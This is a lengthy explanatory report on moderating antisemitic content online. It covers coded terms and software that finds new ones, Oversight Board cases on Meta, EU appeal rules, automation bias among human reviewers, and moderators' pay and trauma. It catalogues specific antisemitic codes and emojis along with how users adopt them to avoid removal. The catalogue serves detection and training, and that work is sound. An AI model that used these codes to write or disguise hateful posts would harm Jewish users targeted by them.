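Suppose 50 of 1,000 posts in a queue are antisemitic. Before training, a moderator catches 60% of them and wrongly flags 2% of the rest, which makes 30 correct flags and 19 false ones. After training, the moderator catches 90% but wrongly flags 10% of the rest, which makes 45 correct flags and 95 false ones, or about two false flags for every correct one. The training would look very successful on a test that contained only antisemitic posts, because such a test can't measure false flags.

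Experts can read too much into a comment as well. In the project report *Decoding Antisemitism*, Becker, Allington and colleagues (2021) discuss a comment under a BBC report on conspiracy theories about Soros, which implied that the film-makers had taken "30 pieces of silver". They acknowledge that this is a common expression for a bribe, but read it as an allusion to Judas's betrayal of Jesus, and so to the old accusation that Jews killed God, and also to the idea of Jewish influence over the media. The 2024 guide also lists the comment as antisemitic. The reading about media influence is plausible because the thread was about Soros, but the commenter never said who had paid. Under the guide's rule for ambiguous comments, a careful moderator could leave this one up.

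Moderators should see plenty of ordinary posts during training, and a second person should check removals that depend on an allusion. The notice to the user should describe what the post communicates without calling its author an antisemite. If the moderator has recorded the premise the post leaves unstated, the user can dispute it on appeal, and the reviewer can see which inference to check.

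## Finding new coded terms and adding them to moderators' reference lists

A refresher course can teach a new code only after somebody has noticed it. The Unmasking Antisemitism project at American University in Washington looks for codes on lightly moderated platforms such as Gab, Telegram and 4chan. Its researchers began with 46 terms from AJC's glossary. People trained in the history of antisemitism then read posts and added 24 more, including "DOTR" ("Day of the Rope", a phrase from a neo-Nazi novel). Melillo, Emami and colleagues list all 24 in *Seeking optimal Human/Machine collaborative practice in antisemitic terminology detection*. Some, such as "1488", were already well known, because the researchers also included old terms whose use was growing.

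### How the software finds a term

The project also built software that suggests new terms, which Kikkisetti, Mustafa and colleagues (2024), in *Using LLMs to discover emerging coded antisemitic hate-speech in extremist social media*, describe. The first step picks out phrases that are frequent in one post but rare in the collection as a whole. The usual measure is TF-IDF, for which *Feature Selection Empowered BERT for Detection of Hate Speech with Vocabulary Augmentation* (2025) gives this formula:

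score = (times the phrase appears in the post ÷ words in the post) × log(number of posts ÷ (1 + posts containing the phrase))

Suppose some users start calling Jews "lamp sellers", a code invented for this example. Nine of 10,000 posts contain the phrase, and one of them uses it twice in 20 words. With natural logarithms, its score in that post is 2/20 × log(10,000 ÷ (9 + 1)), or 0.69. If the post also uses "right now" twice, but 4,999 posts contain that phrase, "right now" scores only 0.07.

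The software kept the 200 most frequent phrases among those with above-average scores. It then dropped its starting terms and any phrase with an openly Jewish reference, since such a phrase would not be coded. This left 94 candidates, including harmless ones such as "New York City".

The second step compares the contexts in which people use the phrases. A BERT model turns the words around each phrase into a list of numbers, and phrases used in similar sentences get similar lists. The researchers first trained the model on 56,000 more posts, because standard BERT lacked the vocabulary.

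A toy version counts how many words near each phrase concern power, such as "control", and how many concern the home, such as "kitchen". Suppose the counts are 8 and 1 for the known term "new world order", 6 and 2 for "lamp sellers", and 1 and 9 for "lamp shades". The software compares these pairs of counts by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two pairs have the same proportions and 0 when they have nothing in common. "Lamp sellers" scores 0.98 against "new world order" and "lamp shades" scores 0.23, so the software would suggest "lamp sellers".

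The software calculates each candidate phrase's average similarity to 14 known coded terms, and repeats this for ten different widths of context. In the best version, it flags a candidate whose average is above the median of all candidates for at least nine of the ten widths. Half the candidates are always above the median, so the software would probably flag some phrases even in a month with no new codes, and people have to check its suggestions.

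Kikkisetti and colleagues compared four versions. Two took their candidates from the words around known terms instead of using TF-IDF, and two gave BERT only a short extract instead of the whole post.

| Source of candidates | Text given to BERT | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words near known terms | Short extract | 0.34 | 1.00 | 0.51 |
| Words near known terms | Whole post | 0.36 | 1.00 | 0.53 |
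| TF-IDF | Short extract | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| TF-IDF | Whole post | 0.63 | 0.83 | 0.72 |

Recall here covers only the antisemitic terms among each version's own candidates. The perfect scores mean that the software recognised all 7 of them, while the best version recognised about 24 of 29. The best version also flagged about 14 harmless phrases, including "end game", from a post that mentioned concentration camps and the "new world order".

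The researchers looked up unfamiliar terms on Google and counted them as antisemitic if the first page of results linked them to antisemitism. A code too new for anyone to have written about would therefore have counted as an error by the software. The scores are better evidence that the software can rediscover documented codes than that it can find undocumented ones.

### People and software on the same posts

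In March 2024, the project had three groups search for new terms in 47,186 posts from January and February that each contained one of the 24 known terms. Three researchers worked without the software and read up to 100 posts per term. One researcher ran the software on the whole collection. In a mixed group of two, one person ran the software and the other checked its suggestions.

| | People only | Software | Mixed |
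|---|---|---|---|
| Terms submitted | 59 | 815, cut to 129 | 40 |
| New antisemitic terms | 10 | 15 | 12 |
| Older antisemitic terms | 5 | 13 | 4 |
| Precision for new terms | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.30 |
| Recall for new terms | 0.31 | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| F1 for new terms | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.33 |
| Hours of human work | 28 | 45 | 41 |

Terms counted only if they appeared in at least 20 posts the following month. The three researchers in the first group cut the software's list from 815 terms to 129. Without that cut, its precision would have been under 2%. They also rated every group's results, including their own. Recall was measured against the 32 new terms that the three groups found between them, so the true figures are lower.

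The people-only group and the software group had no rated term in common. Melillo and colleagues conclude that neither can replace the other, but much of the difference may come from the kind of term each looked for. The software group's 28 useful terms were all phrases, while the people-only group's 15 were all single words, hashtags or abbreviations. Kikkisetti and colleagues had excluded single words from the software because they could not filter them well. At least 13 of the 28 phrases were known search terms or were built on one, such as "wef puppet" (WEF is the World Economic Forum).

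Readers can sometimes learn a code from a single post. One user mentioned an old abbreviation for the murder of Jews and added that "the kids are now calling" it TKD. Software that ranks phrases by frequency needs more examples than that. A companion program by Mustafa and Japkowicz (2024), in *Monitoring the evolution of antisemitic discourse on extremist social media using BERT*, groups posts by theme and tracks how the themes change. It splits off a new theme only when the posts that don't fit amount to at least 15% of a batch, so it may also overlook a code that few people use yet.

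### How long terms last

According to the project's leaders in The Conversation, new terms usually come from a few influential people in antisemitic circles, whose followers either adopt or drop them. "Cultural Marxism" grew out of the belief that Jewish intellectuals want to subvert Western culture, and it spread into general use. Many people who use it now probably don't know its origin, so moderators' lists should be updated to describe it as a weaker sign of antisemitism than it once was.

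"Jew jab", which presents Covid vaccines as a Jewish plot, "soon disappeared", in the leaders' words. But Melillo and colleagues still rated it as new and frequent in March 2024, more than three years after the first vaccinations. It may have disappeared from mainstream platforms before then, or from all platforms afterwards. A trainer who dropped the term after a year would have done so too early, at least for extremist platforms.

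It can be hard to tell whether a code has fallen out of use when it is also a common word. In 2016, users began using the names of technology companies as codes for ethnic groups to avoid automatic removal. "Skype", which resembles a slur, stood for Jews. In the 2024 experiment, 45% of the posts contained "skype", but nearly all were about the video-call service, and all three groups gave up on them. Melillo and colleagues treat the code as having fallen out of use, but the groups could easily have missed 200 hateful uses, which would have made up less than 1% of those posts.

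Nobody seems to have measured how long coded terms typically last, so there is no firm basis for a single training interval. These cases suggest an annual course is enough for codes that last for years. Moderators need a brief notice about codes that appear after an event, like the paraglider emojis after 7 October 2023, as soon as someone confirms the meaning. A monthly count like the one in the experiment would help trainers decide which terms to stop teaching. Those terms should stay on the reference list in case people start using them again.

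### How an alert reaches a platform

Many alerts come from outside organisations. CyberWell, a Tel Aviv nonprofit, is a "trusted partner" of Meta, TikTok and YouTube, so it can report posts to them directly. Its software monitors posts in English and Arabic, and its analysts check posts before reporting them. CyberWell's *Hate in Plain Sight* (2025) describes alerts about the juice box emoji ("juice" sounds like "Jews"), the phrase "tiny hat", and emojis that portray Jews as animals or devils.

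CyberWell also found 64 TikTok accounts using "Jill Kews", a spoonerism of "kill Jews". TikTok banned most of them after the alert. Banning accounts stops those users but doesn't teach moderators to recognise the phrase elsewhere, so CyberWell also asked platforms to train moderators on emoji codes and to flag risky combinations, such as a juice box next to an antisemitic keyword.

An alert can also lead a platform to clarify its rules. According to CyberWell's *Online Antisemitism 2024 Annual Report* (2025), TikTok credited CyberWell with prompting it to recognise denial of the sexual violence on 7 October as prohibited content. TikTok later extended the prohibition to all denial of the attack.

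Moderators can still miss a code that is on their list. *Emojis Targeting Black People* (2026), by the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's moderation decisions, concerns two posts that used monkey emojis for Black people. Meta's internal guidance already listed the monkey emoji as a possible racist comparison, and 74 users had reported the posts. A classifier judged the Brazilian post harmless, and in the Irish case the classifier could not tell that the comment was in English. Human reviewers then left both up on appeal. Meta blamed unclear context, incomplete review, misapplied guidance, and language and software problems. It removed the posts only after the Board took the cases.

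The Board told Meta to audit its training data and keep adding new hateful uses of emojis to it. Meta replies in *Emojis Targeting Black People Bundle* (2025, updated April 2026) that it generally updates the data every day, partly from user reports, and continuously monitors its classifiers' precision. These measures may not reveal a new code that both the classifier and users miss.

### Recording innocent uses

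The Oversight Board's *Symbols Adopted by Dangerous Organizations* (2025) shows how Meta manages a reference list. Meta sorts symbols linked to banned groups and ideologies into three categories.

| Group | Typical use | Meta's approach |
|---|---|---|
| First, very short | Well-known sign of a banned group | Treats the symbol itself as a violation |
| Second, much larger | Mostly linked to a banned group or ideology | Removes it unless the context is allowed, such as political discussion |
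| Third, very short | Also common in harmless posts | Has specialists judge the context |

The Odal rune, a letter of an old European alphabet, is in the third group. The Nazis adopted it, and white supremacists still use it. The Board agreed with Meta that one post with the rune could stay up because it described the symbol neutrally and advertised artwork. It also agreed that another should come down because it combined the rune with a swastika, rifle symbols and the slogan "Defend Europe". Meta also removes symbols in the third group if they appear without a caption or other context, so it can remove a post that contains only a picture of the rune.

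Meta told the Board that it continuously updates the second group but had never systematically audited the first or third. The Board asked for a clear, evidence-based process for adding symbols and assigning each to a group. It also asked Meta to run regular audits to remove symbols that no longer meet the criteria, and to explain publicly how it creates and enforces the list.

The Board advised Meta to use research on how people use symbols and to build an automatic warning for surges in wrongly removed posts, but it stopped short of asking Meta to record each symbol's innocent uses. Meta did not collect detailed enough data to show how often it removed innocent posts.

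In *Symbols Adopted By Dangerous Organizations* (2025), Meta fully accepted only one of four requests, which was to publish its definition of "references" to banned groups. It promised to assess whether the other three were feasible. Meta already had a system that warns staff when a stored image or video matches many harmless posts, but it mainly covers media files, so it is unlikely to help with a coded word or an emoji in a comment.

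A list for moderators could go further than the Board asked and put innocent uses beside the coded meaning. The Board's own research on the monkey emoji is a good model. It examined the most popular public posts with the emoji and found that people used it mostly for animal videos, memes and pranks. In discussions of Black people, some used it as an insult, some to condemn racism, and others apparently to joke about themselves. An entry could look like this:

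| Field | Invented entry for the juice box emoji |
|---|---|
| Coded meaning | Jews, from the sound of "juice" |
| Innocent uses | Drinks, children's lunches, posts explaining the code |
| Evidence needed | The thread or nearby words point to Jews |
| Source and date | CyberWell alert, December 2025 |
| Next check | Monthly count and a sample of uses |

A list can't cover every disguise. The Antisemitism Policy Trust, a British charity, describes AI-generated pictures in which a swastika or Hitler's face becomes visible only from a distance in its *Response to Meta’s Oversight Board Consultation Regarding Symbols Adopted by Dangerous Organisations* (2025). Google's Gemini recognised an openly antisemitic picture but missed the hidden images. Newer models may do better, but moderators will still need to know about this technique.

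### When platforms reject specialists' reports

AKVAH's *Tech-giganternes manglende moderation af antisemitisk indhold* (2026) describes what happened after its specialists reported 116 antisemitic comments on Facebook and 118 antisemitic items on TikTok between August and December 2025. AKVAH, the unit of Denmark's Jewish community that records antisemitic incidents, judged them against the platforms' own rules and Danish criminal law. Coded or visual antisemitism made up 16% of the Facebook comments and 71% of the TikTok items.

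| Reported as | Removed by Facebook | Removed by TikTok |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of platform rules | 10 of 94 (11%) | 24 of 95 (25%) |
| Illegal content | 17 of 36 (47%) | 21 of 25 (84%) |
| All items | 27 of 116 (23%) | 45 of 118 (38%) |

AKVAH reported 16 items both ways, so the first two rows add up to more than the last. The platforms removed 72 of the 234 items, or 31%. Part of the gap between the two kinds of report may be because AKVAH reserved the legal route for more serious items. But Meta left up 14 comments that AKVAH had reported as rule violations, then removed 9 of them when AKVAH reported them as illegal. Reviewing the comments a second time may have contributed to the removals, but this is still the study's best evidence that the reporting route affects the outcome. The legal route took 16 clicks on Facebook, compared with 8 for an ordinary report.

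AKVAH saw no clear pattern in whether explicit or coded items were removed. The study doesn't give separate removal rates for the two, so it can't show whether moderators failed to understand the codes.

These removal rates are not error rates. AKVAH campaigns against antisemitism and chose what to report. It searched pages and profiles where it expected to find antisemitism, and TikTok's algorithm then recommended more to its account. The platforms may have disagreed with some of its judgements. Even if every judgement was right, the sample could not include posts that a platform had already removed. Suppose a platform removes 900 of 1,000 antisemitic comments before anyone reports them. A group then reports 50 of the remaining 100, and the platform removes 15. The removal rate for reports is 30%, but the platform has removed 91.5% of all the antisemitic comments.

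The same caution applies to high removal rates. According to Israel National News, CyberWell put the 2025 removal rates for Holocaust denial and distortion at about 94% on TikTok and 77% on Meta's platforms. CyberWell also found that such content had become less common, partly because users had switched to codes. If the hardest cases move out of a category, its removal rate can rise without any improvement in moderation.

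### Do published lists help evaders?

Meta refuses to publish its full list of banned organisations and ideologies, arguing that publication could endanger its staff and help "bad actors" evade enforcement. The 2016 codes show that people change their vocabulary to avoid removal. They could use a public list of new codes to see which ones moderators had noticed.

Publishing what a code means probably reveals little to the people who use it, since they already know. Moderators, researchers and targeted users need the explanation. People trying to evade moderation would gain more from learning which combinations trigger removal and at what score. A platform could publish meanings, innocent uses and its criteria for listing a term, while keeping its detection settings private. It could also send very recent codes to moderators first and publish them later.

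Automatic removal is the main risk to innocent users, whether the list is public or secret. Even a phrase that many people find threatening may need a human decision. Arab News' *Meta body rules pro-Palestine phrase ‘from the river to the sea’* reports that the Oversight Board rejected automatic removal of that phrase because a blanket ban would hinder protected political speech.

People who oppose antisemitism can lose their posts too. The Algemeiner's *TikTok Faces Calls to Address Report of ‘Disturbing’ Censorship of Jewish Users* (2021) describes Jewish creators whose replies to antisemitic comments disappeared. TikTok also removed a repost of its own video for Holocaust Memorial Day. The creators didn't know why, and some suspected mass reporting by hostile users, so word lists may not have been the cause.

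The Antisemitism Policy Trust recommends giving a group of experienced moderators special training and sending them the complex cases. It argues that this would also reduce wrongful removals. A randomised trial of the training could test this if the posts checked include some that contain listed terms but that moderators left up.

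## When a decision on one post needs a person: a Holocaust-denial meme and the EU's rule on appeals

On 8 September 2020, an Instagram user with about 10,000 followers posted a picture of Squidward, a character from the children's cartoon SpongeBob SquarePants. A speech bubble headed "Fun Facts About The Holocaust" contained common claims of Holocaust deniers, including that the Nazis could not have murdered six million Jews, based on supposed population figures, and that the crematorium chimneys at Auschwitz were built after the war. Other users reported the post six times, and two moderators looked at it, but Meta removed it only after the Oversight Board took up the case in 2023.

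### Six reports and an appeal

The Oversight Board's *Holocaust Denial* (2024) describes how Meta handled each report. The table separates reports made before 12 October 2020, when Meta explicitly banned Holocaust denial, from later ones.

| | Handled by software | Reviewed by a person |
|---|---|---|
| Reports before the ban | 3 | 1 (7 October 2020) |
| Reports after the ban | 1 | 1 (25 May 2023) |
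| Appeal, May 2023 | 1 | 0 |

The software either classified the post as harmless or closed the report without assessing it. Meta had introduced automatic closure early in the Covid pandemic, when it had fewer moderators available, and kept open only reports that might be high-risk. It was still using this system in May 2023, when a moderator rejected a user's report and the user appealed. The software closed the appeal, so nobody reviewed the post again.

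The first moderator's decision is easier to defend than the second's. It came five days before Meta explicitly banned Holocaust denial. Meta told the Board that at the time it removed Holocaust denial only if the post also broke another rule. The Board thought this post did, because Meta already prohibited mocking the victims of hate crimes. The second moderator reviewed the post after the ban, and Meta accepts that leaving it up was a mistake.

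Nobody can say why the second moderator got it wrong, because Meta doesn't require moderators who handle ordinary reports to record their reasons for leaving a post up. The moderator may not have recognised the claims as Holocaust denial, or may have taken the cartoon for a joke. Teaching moderators the history of Holocaust denial would help with the first mistake but not necessarily with the second.

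Meta allows satire of hateful views, and the author later told the Board that the meme was a parody of far-right beliefs. The Board found no sign of parody in the picture, which repeated deniers' usual claims without exaggerating them. The best evidence against the satire defence was in the comments, where the author had answered critics by insisting that the claims were "real history", so a moderator who saw only the picture would have missed it.

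A minority of the Board disagreed that Meta should remove Holocaust denial, arguing that Meta had not shown why milder measures, such as warning labels, would be insufficient. But they were disputing the rule itself, which the second moderator had failed to apply.

Coded language can't explain every failure of this kind. The Oversight Board's *Hateful memes video montage* (2024) concerns a three-minute Facebook video from August 2023 that praised the Nazi military, used slurs and claimed that Jews control the media. In the caption, the user predicted that the post would get their page suspended. Users reported it, but Meta left it up until the Board asked about it. Disputed cases like these can't show how often Meta makes such mistakes.

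### Measuring how well Meta enforces the ban

When the Board asked how effectively Meta removed Holocaust denial, the company had no data. Its moderators labelled such posts "hate speech" and had no way to record which type. The Board recommended that Meta measure its accuracy on Holocaust denial specifically, including posts it removed by mistake. It also asked Meta to say publicly whether it had ended its pandemic automation.

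Meta accepted the first recommendation in part, according to its *Holocaust Denial Post*, last updated in March 2024. The company said it would analyse its accuracy on Holocaust denial in selected markets and share the results directly with the Board. Otherwise, it would keep measuring denial as part of a wider category, "harmful stereotypes", because its classifiers work better with one label for the whole category.

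That may be a good reason to train classifiers on the wider category, but an average for the category can hide a serious failure. Suppose 5% of the decisions in it concern Holocaust denial. If Meta gets 98% of the other decisions right but only 40% of those on denial, its accuracy for the category is still 95%. A random sample of 385 decisions on denial would reveal the problem. Without a separate label for denial, though, checkers would have to read about 7,700 decisions from the category to find that many.

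On the second recommendation, Meta replied that it no longer used automation to make up for the pandemic's staff shortage. However, software was still deciding some appeals. Meta had changed the system's settings but kept its internal Covid label, which was hard to remove. Users whose appeals went through the system received a message saying that Meta's technology had made a standard decision.

It is unclear what became of the promised analysis. The index of Meta's progress report for the second half of 2024 does not list the case. In the same report, Meta cited limited resources when it declined another of the Board's requests, to track how common antisemitic content and other attacks on particular groups are on its platforms.

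The lack of data still mattered in 2026, when the Oversight Board published *Reported AI-Generated Image of Jewish Man With the Devil*. A Facebook user had posted the image in November 2025 with a caption blaming Jews for every "evil force" on the planet. Meta again left the post up until the Board asked about it. By then, Meta had told the Board that it was relying more on user reports and less on its own detection to find hateful conduct. Mistakes in handling reports therefore matter more, because a post wrongly left up after a report may never be checked again. Meta had launched a first version of a new system for measuring its accuracy, but had not yet shared the hate speech data with the Board.

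Outside tests are a poor substitute for those data. Jewish Insider's *Meta defends content moderation policies* (2026) cites an ADL finding that Instagram failed to remove 93% of the hateful and extremist content the group had reported. Meta replied that it had removed over two thirds of the flagged posts and accounts before the ADL published its report. Both can be true, because the ADL had allowed two weeks for a response and Meta may have removed most of the material after that. Tuchman (2026), in *Is Meta Hallucinating Its Holocaust Denial Ban?*, describes finding several examples of denial on Meta's platforms in 90 seconds, which shows that the ban has gaps but not how large they are.

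At a conference covered by Jewish Insider, Meta's director of content policy, Ben Good, said that LLMs are "really good at understanding coded language and context", including in Holocaust denial. That may well be true of the newest models, but the article gives no accuracy figure. The Board had asked for such a figure two years earlier.

### What EU law requires of an appeal

The user who reported the meme would have stronger rights in the EU today. The Digital Services Act gives people at least six months to complain free of charge about a moderation decision, including a decision to leave up a post they reported. The platform must explain its decision on the complaint. Under Article 20(6), "appropriately qualified staff" must supervise these decisions, and the platform can't make them "solely on the basis of automated means".

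The Act did not yet apply to Instagram at the time of the May 2023 appeal. The largest platforms, including Instagram, had to comply from late August of that year, and the Act has applied to all online intermediaries since 17 February 2024, according to European Sources Online. If a user in the EU made the same appeal now, Meta could not lawfully let software close it without any human involvement. Meta would also have to explain why it was leaving the post up, which the second moderator never had to do. A user who lost could go to an independent settlement body, but its decision would not bind Meta.

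Article 20(6) covers only complaints about earlier decisions. Software may still make the first decision on a report, as it did four times with the meme. If someone reports a post as illegal, Article 16 requires the platform to disclose any use of automation when it gives its decision. Holocaust denial is a crime in Germany, so a user there could file such a report.

A third moderator reviewing the appeal could easily have made the same mistake as the second if they had the same training and guidance. The requirement for qualified staff may therefore matter more than the ban on fully automated decisions, but Article 20 does not define "appropriately qualified". For this meme, it should at least mean being able to recognise the standard claims of Holocaust deniers.

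The wording is also unclear about how closely staff must be involved. It could mean that a qualified person must consider every complaint, or that staff may supervise a system that settles most complaints and check only some of them. The Act's preamble supports the stricter reading, since it calls for human review of complaints where platforms use automated means.

Platforms have a strong financial reason to prefer the looser one. Spending one minute on each of the 165 million appeals the European Commission has counted would take 2.75 million hours, or about 1,600 years of full-time work. Spending ten seconds on each would take about 270 years, but ten seconds is hardly enough to look at a picture and find the author's comment under it.

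#### Error rates for software, headcounts for people

Article 15 of the Act requires platforms, except small ones, to report on their moderation at least once a year and to include indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated tools. Article 42 requires the largest platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to report every six months and to break the accuracy figures down by language. They must also report how many people moderate in each official EU language, their qualifications and language skills, and the training and support they receive.

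The reports have started to show how much the software misses. Facebook reported a recall of 0.52 for its automated moderation in the second half of 2025, according to figures that Trujillo and colleagues collected. But the two articles don't require platforms to report an error rate for human moderators, so a platform could report a large, well-trained German-speaking staff without knowing how many of them would recognise Holocaust denial.

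Platforms have to report how many decisions they reverse after a complaint, which reveals some human errors. In May 2023, the software closed the appeal and left the moderator's mistaken decision in place, so it would not have counted as a reversal and would have looked correct in the figures.

#### Enforcement in the EU and the rules in Britain

Regulators have so far paid attention to whether users can appeal at all. heise online's *Irish media regulator investigates X for DSA violations in content moderation* reports that a Berlin court declined to hear a lawsuit over antisemitic posts on X because the company has its European base in Ireland. On 12 November 2025, the Irish media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, opened an investigation into X's handling of complaints. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Coimisiún na Meán opened investigation into X over alleged non-compliance*, one question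 is whether users can appeal when X leaves up a post they reported for breaking its rules. Another is whether X tells people the outcome of their reports. Even a ruling against X on these points might not settle how much of an appeal a person must decide.

In a preliminary finding against Meta in October 2025, the European Commission said that Facebook and Instagram did not let users add explanations or evidence when they appealed. With such a feature, the person who reported the Squidward meme could have pointed out the "real history" comment.

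In its first codes of practice on illegal content under Britain's Online Safety Act, in force since March 2025, Ofcom recommends that large services and those with several kinds of serious risk train their moderators. If a service finds that its moderators don't understand a particular kind of illegal content well enough, it should give them training and materials on it. Services may choose other measures if these meet their legal duties. The codes give more detail than Article 20 on what moderators need to learn, but they contain no general rule like Article 20(6) on who decides an appeal. They also might not cover the meme, because Holocaust denial is not in itself a crime in Britain.

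### Does a person correct the machine?

Laws that require human review rely on a person noticing when the software is wrong. Automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system too readily, can keep reviewers from noticing. They may follow a wrong recommendation, or overlook a problem because the system gave no warning. The Board did not say in its decision whether the two moderators knew what the software had concluded about the meme, so the case does not prove automation bias, and they may have made their mistakes independently of the software.

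For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of the scans correctly when the suggestion was right, but only about 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were about 82% and 46%. The radiologists did not rate any scans without a suggestion, so the experiment can't show how many they would have got wrong by themselves.

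The effect on moderators could be smaller, since an ordinary reader can often see that a post is hateful, while a scan is hard to interpret. But it could also be larger, because moderators work faster and see many more cases. The risk is probably greatest with coded posts, because a moderator who doesn't know the code has little reason to doubt a "harmless" verdict.

Deferring to the software can make human review much less effective. In an invented example, users appeal 1,000 automated decisions, of which 300 are wrong. If moderators judge every appeal afresh and are right 85% of the time, they correct 255 errors but reverse 105 correct decisions, which leaves 150 wrong decisions. If they accept the software's decision without thinking in half of the cases, 225 wrong decisions remain, so the review reduces the total by 75 instead of 150.

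An outsider could not detect the problem from the number of reversals. In this example, moderators who judge every appeal afresh reverse 36% of the decisions, and those who defer half the time reverse 18%. The outsider might take the lower figure as a sign of better software, because if moderators never deferred, a reversal rate of 18% would mean that the software had been wrong in only about 4% of the appealed cases.

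Human review can also make decisions worse. If the software really were wrong in only 4% of cases, moderators who are right 85% of the time would turn 40 errors per 1,000 cases into 150. Their time is better spent on appeals than on random posts, because people are more likely to appeal when a decision is wrong. But as software improves, review by hurried or poorly trained moderators becomes harder to justify, and a platform needs accuracy figures for both the software and the moderators to know which to trust.

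### When review is more than a formality

Moderators need enough time to reach their own view. A trained moderator could have decided on the Squidward meme without researching pre-war population statistics, because they would have recognised the claim about Auschwitz at once. A moderator who doesn't recognise the claim needs time to look it up or permission to pass the post to a specialist, and a strict time target discourages them from doing either.

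Moderators also need more information than the software used. The Oversight Board has asked Meta to let them see every image in a multi-image post, even when the system sends only one for review. In its report for the second half of 2025, Meta was still assessing whether to do this. It was also still considering a 2021 request to prioritise human review of appeals that claim an exception, such as satire or condemnation. The conversation around a post is most likely to change the decision in these appeals.

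A second review helps little if the reviewer can't apply the exceptions. Meta's cross-check programme gives posts from certain accounts extra layers of review to prevent wrongful removals. In its report for the second half of 2024, Meta wrote that it could not guarantee that second-layer staff were equipped to apply policies that depend on context. It had moved its regional experts to the final layer.

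Moderators must also be free to overrule the software without penalty. If a platform scores them by how often they agree with its classifier, a moderator who correctly reverses a decision loses points, so it is safer to agree. Scoring them against specialists' labels avoids this. If moderators recorded a short reason for every decision on an appeal, including decisions to leave a post up, a supervisor could see whether they had understood the post.

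To find out whether moderators defer to the software, a platform could hide the software's decision in a random share of appeals and compare how often moderators reverse it. If they reversed 36% of decisions when they couldn't see them and 18% when they could, about 100 appeals in each group would usually be enough to detect the difference. The queue has to mix removed posts with posts that stayed up and hide which is which, or moderators can guess the software's decision. Specialists should then label the same posts, because a moderator who disagrees with the software more often is not necessarily right more often.

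## Meta's human reviewers and their replacement by language models

For years, most of the people who reviewed posts for Meta worked for other companies. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) names Accenture as one of these companies, and the outsourcing firm Sama hired reviewers in Nairobi. In 2026 Meta began replacing these reviewers with LLMs. The change spares people a job that has made some of them ill, but leaves fewer people who could notice the models' mistakes.

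### Pay and lawsuits

Moderators usually have 10 to 30 seconds for a decision and sometimes make thousands in a shift, according to *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*. An eight-hour shift without breaks allows 960 decisions at 30 seconds each or 2,880 at 10 seconds, so anyone who makes thousands must work near the faster pace. Some posts are banal, such as spam, while others show violence or sexual abuse.

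The reviewers' pay was low. In 2019, reviewers at one contractor's office in Arizona earned $28,800 a year, about an eighth of the median Facebook employee's pay. Time magazine reported in 2022 that some of Sama's moderators in Nairobi took home as little as $1.50 an hour. Kenyan contractors who labelled extreme content to train an early ChatGPT model also got less than $2 an hour, according to RMIT's *The Repost* (2026).

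Selena Scola, a former moderator in California, sued Facebook in 2018 after developing post-traumatic stress disorder. In May 2020 the company agreed to pay $52 million to settle the case, which covered 11,250 current and former moderators in four states, an average of about $4,600 each before legal fees. Each moderator was to receive at least $1,000, and those with a diagnosis could claim more. Facebook also promised counselling and review tools that mute the sound and show videos in black and white by default.

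The Kenyan cases have lasted longer. Daniel Motaung, a former moderator, sued Meta and Sama in 2022, and more than 180 others sued in 2023 after losing their jobs. Meta argued that Kenyan courts had no jurisdiction over it, but Kenya's Court of Appeal ruled in September 2024 that the cases could go ahead. Muthoni reports another suit in *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*. One worker in that suit accuses Meta and Sama of abuse and intimidation. The 30 moderators are claiming 3.6 billion shillings, which comes to 120 million per person, or over $900,000 at 130 shillings to the dollar.

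Ngugi (2026), in *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators*, describes the main question as whether Meta can avoid responsibility for the moderators' welfare because it never formally employed them. That question was still open in mid-November 2026. The Oversight Lab, a human rights group, wants compensation for the workers and tighter regulation of outsourcing. It argues that workers now have to pursue a contractor and cannot hold the company that benefits from their work accountable.

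### How much harm, and what reduces it

Ian Kanyanya, a psychiatrist at Kenyatta National Hospital, assessed 144 of the moderators who were suing in the Kenyan litigation and found severe or extremely severe PTSD symptoms in 81% of them. The moderators had volunteered for the assessment and had a claim to support, so the figure can't be used as a rate for the whole profession, but it is still credible evidence that many people came to serious harm. *Secondary Trauma by Internet Content Moderation* (Martinez-Sadurni, Casanovas and colleagues, 2024) describes a single PTSD case from a Barcelona hospital, which supports the diagnosis but can't show how common it is.

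Surveys of moderators outside the lawsuits find lower rates. Ruth Spence and colleagues surveyed about 200 moderators for a study published in 2024, and over a quarter reported moderate to severe psychological distress. Distress was higher among those who saw disturbing content more often. A survey taken at one point in time can't prove that the content caused the distress, but that is the obvious explanation, and it fits what researchers have long known about police officers and social workers.

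There is less evidence on what helps moderators. *When Testing AI Tests Us* cites research by Spence's group in which moderators who talked to their colleagues had lower distress, as did those with mental health services available to them. Using the services made no significant difference, but the people who seek counselling are probably the most distressed to begin with, so this doesn't show that counselling fails. Some moderators avoided counsellors for fear of traumatising them. Others had no insurance, and one contractor had to ask full-time colleagues for money to see her psychiatrist.

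Changing how the material looks can also help. In 2019 Google researchers tested greyscale images in a live review queue and found that they reduced the emotional effect on reviewers. Fully blurred images were harder to work with.

The surest way to protect moderators is to show them less graphic material, which is the best argument for automation. But the effect on each moderator depends on which posts the software takes over. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 posts a moderator reads each day are graphic. If software takes over half of the queue, all of it harmless, and the moderator still reads 1,000 posts a day, 200 of them will be graphic. Fewer moderators would see graphic posts, but each would see twice as many. If the software took over the graphic posts instead, every moderator's exposure would fall.

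### The cost of reading

At 30 seconds each, reviewing a million posts would take one person about 8,300 hours, or almost five years of full-time work. A random sample of 1,000 takes about eight hours. The GitHub researchers read conversations at roughly this pace, though antisemitism specialists need longer. The table adds what a proper sample check requires, using the EU's 24 official languages as an example.

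| Task | Labels | Time per label | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read all 1,000,000 posts once | 1,000,000 | 30 seconds | 8,333 |
| Read a sample of 1,000 once | 1,000 | 30 seconds | 8 |
| Have two people label the sample | 2,000 | 30 seconds | 17 |
| Do this in 24 languages | 48,000 | 30 seconds | 400 |
| Allow specialists two minutes | 48,000 | 2 minutes | 1,600 |
| Train two specialists per language for a week | | | 1,920 |

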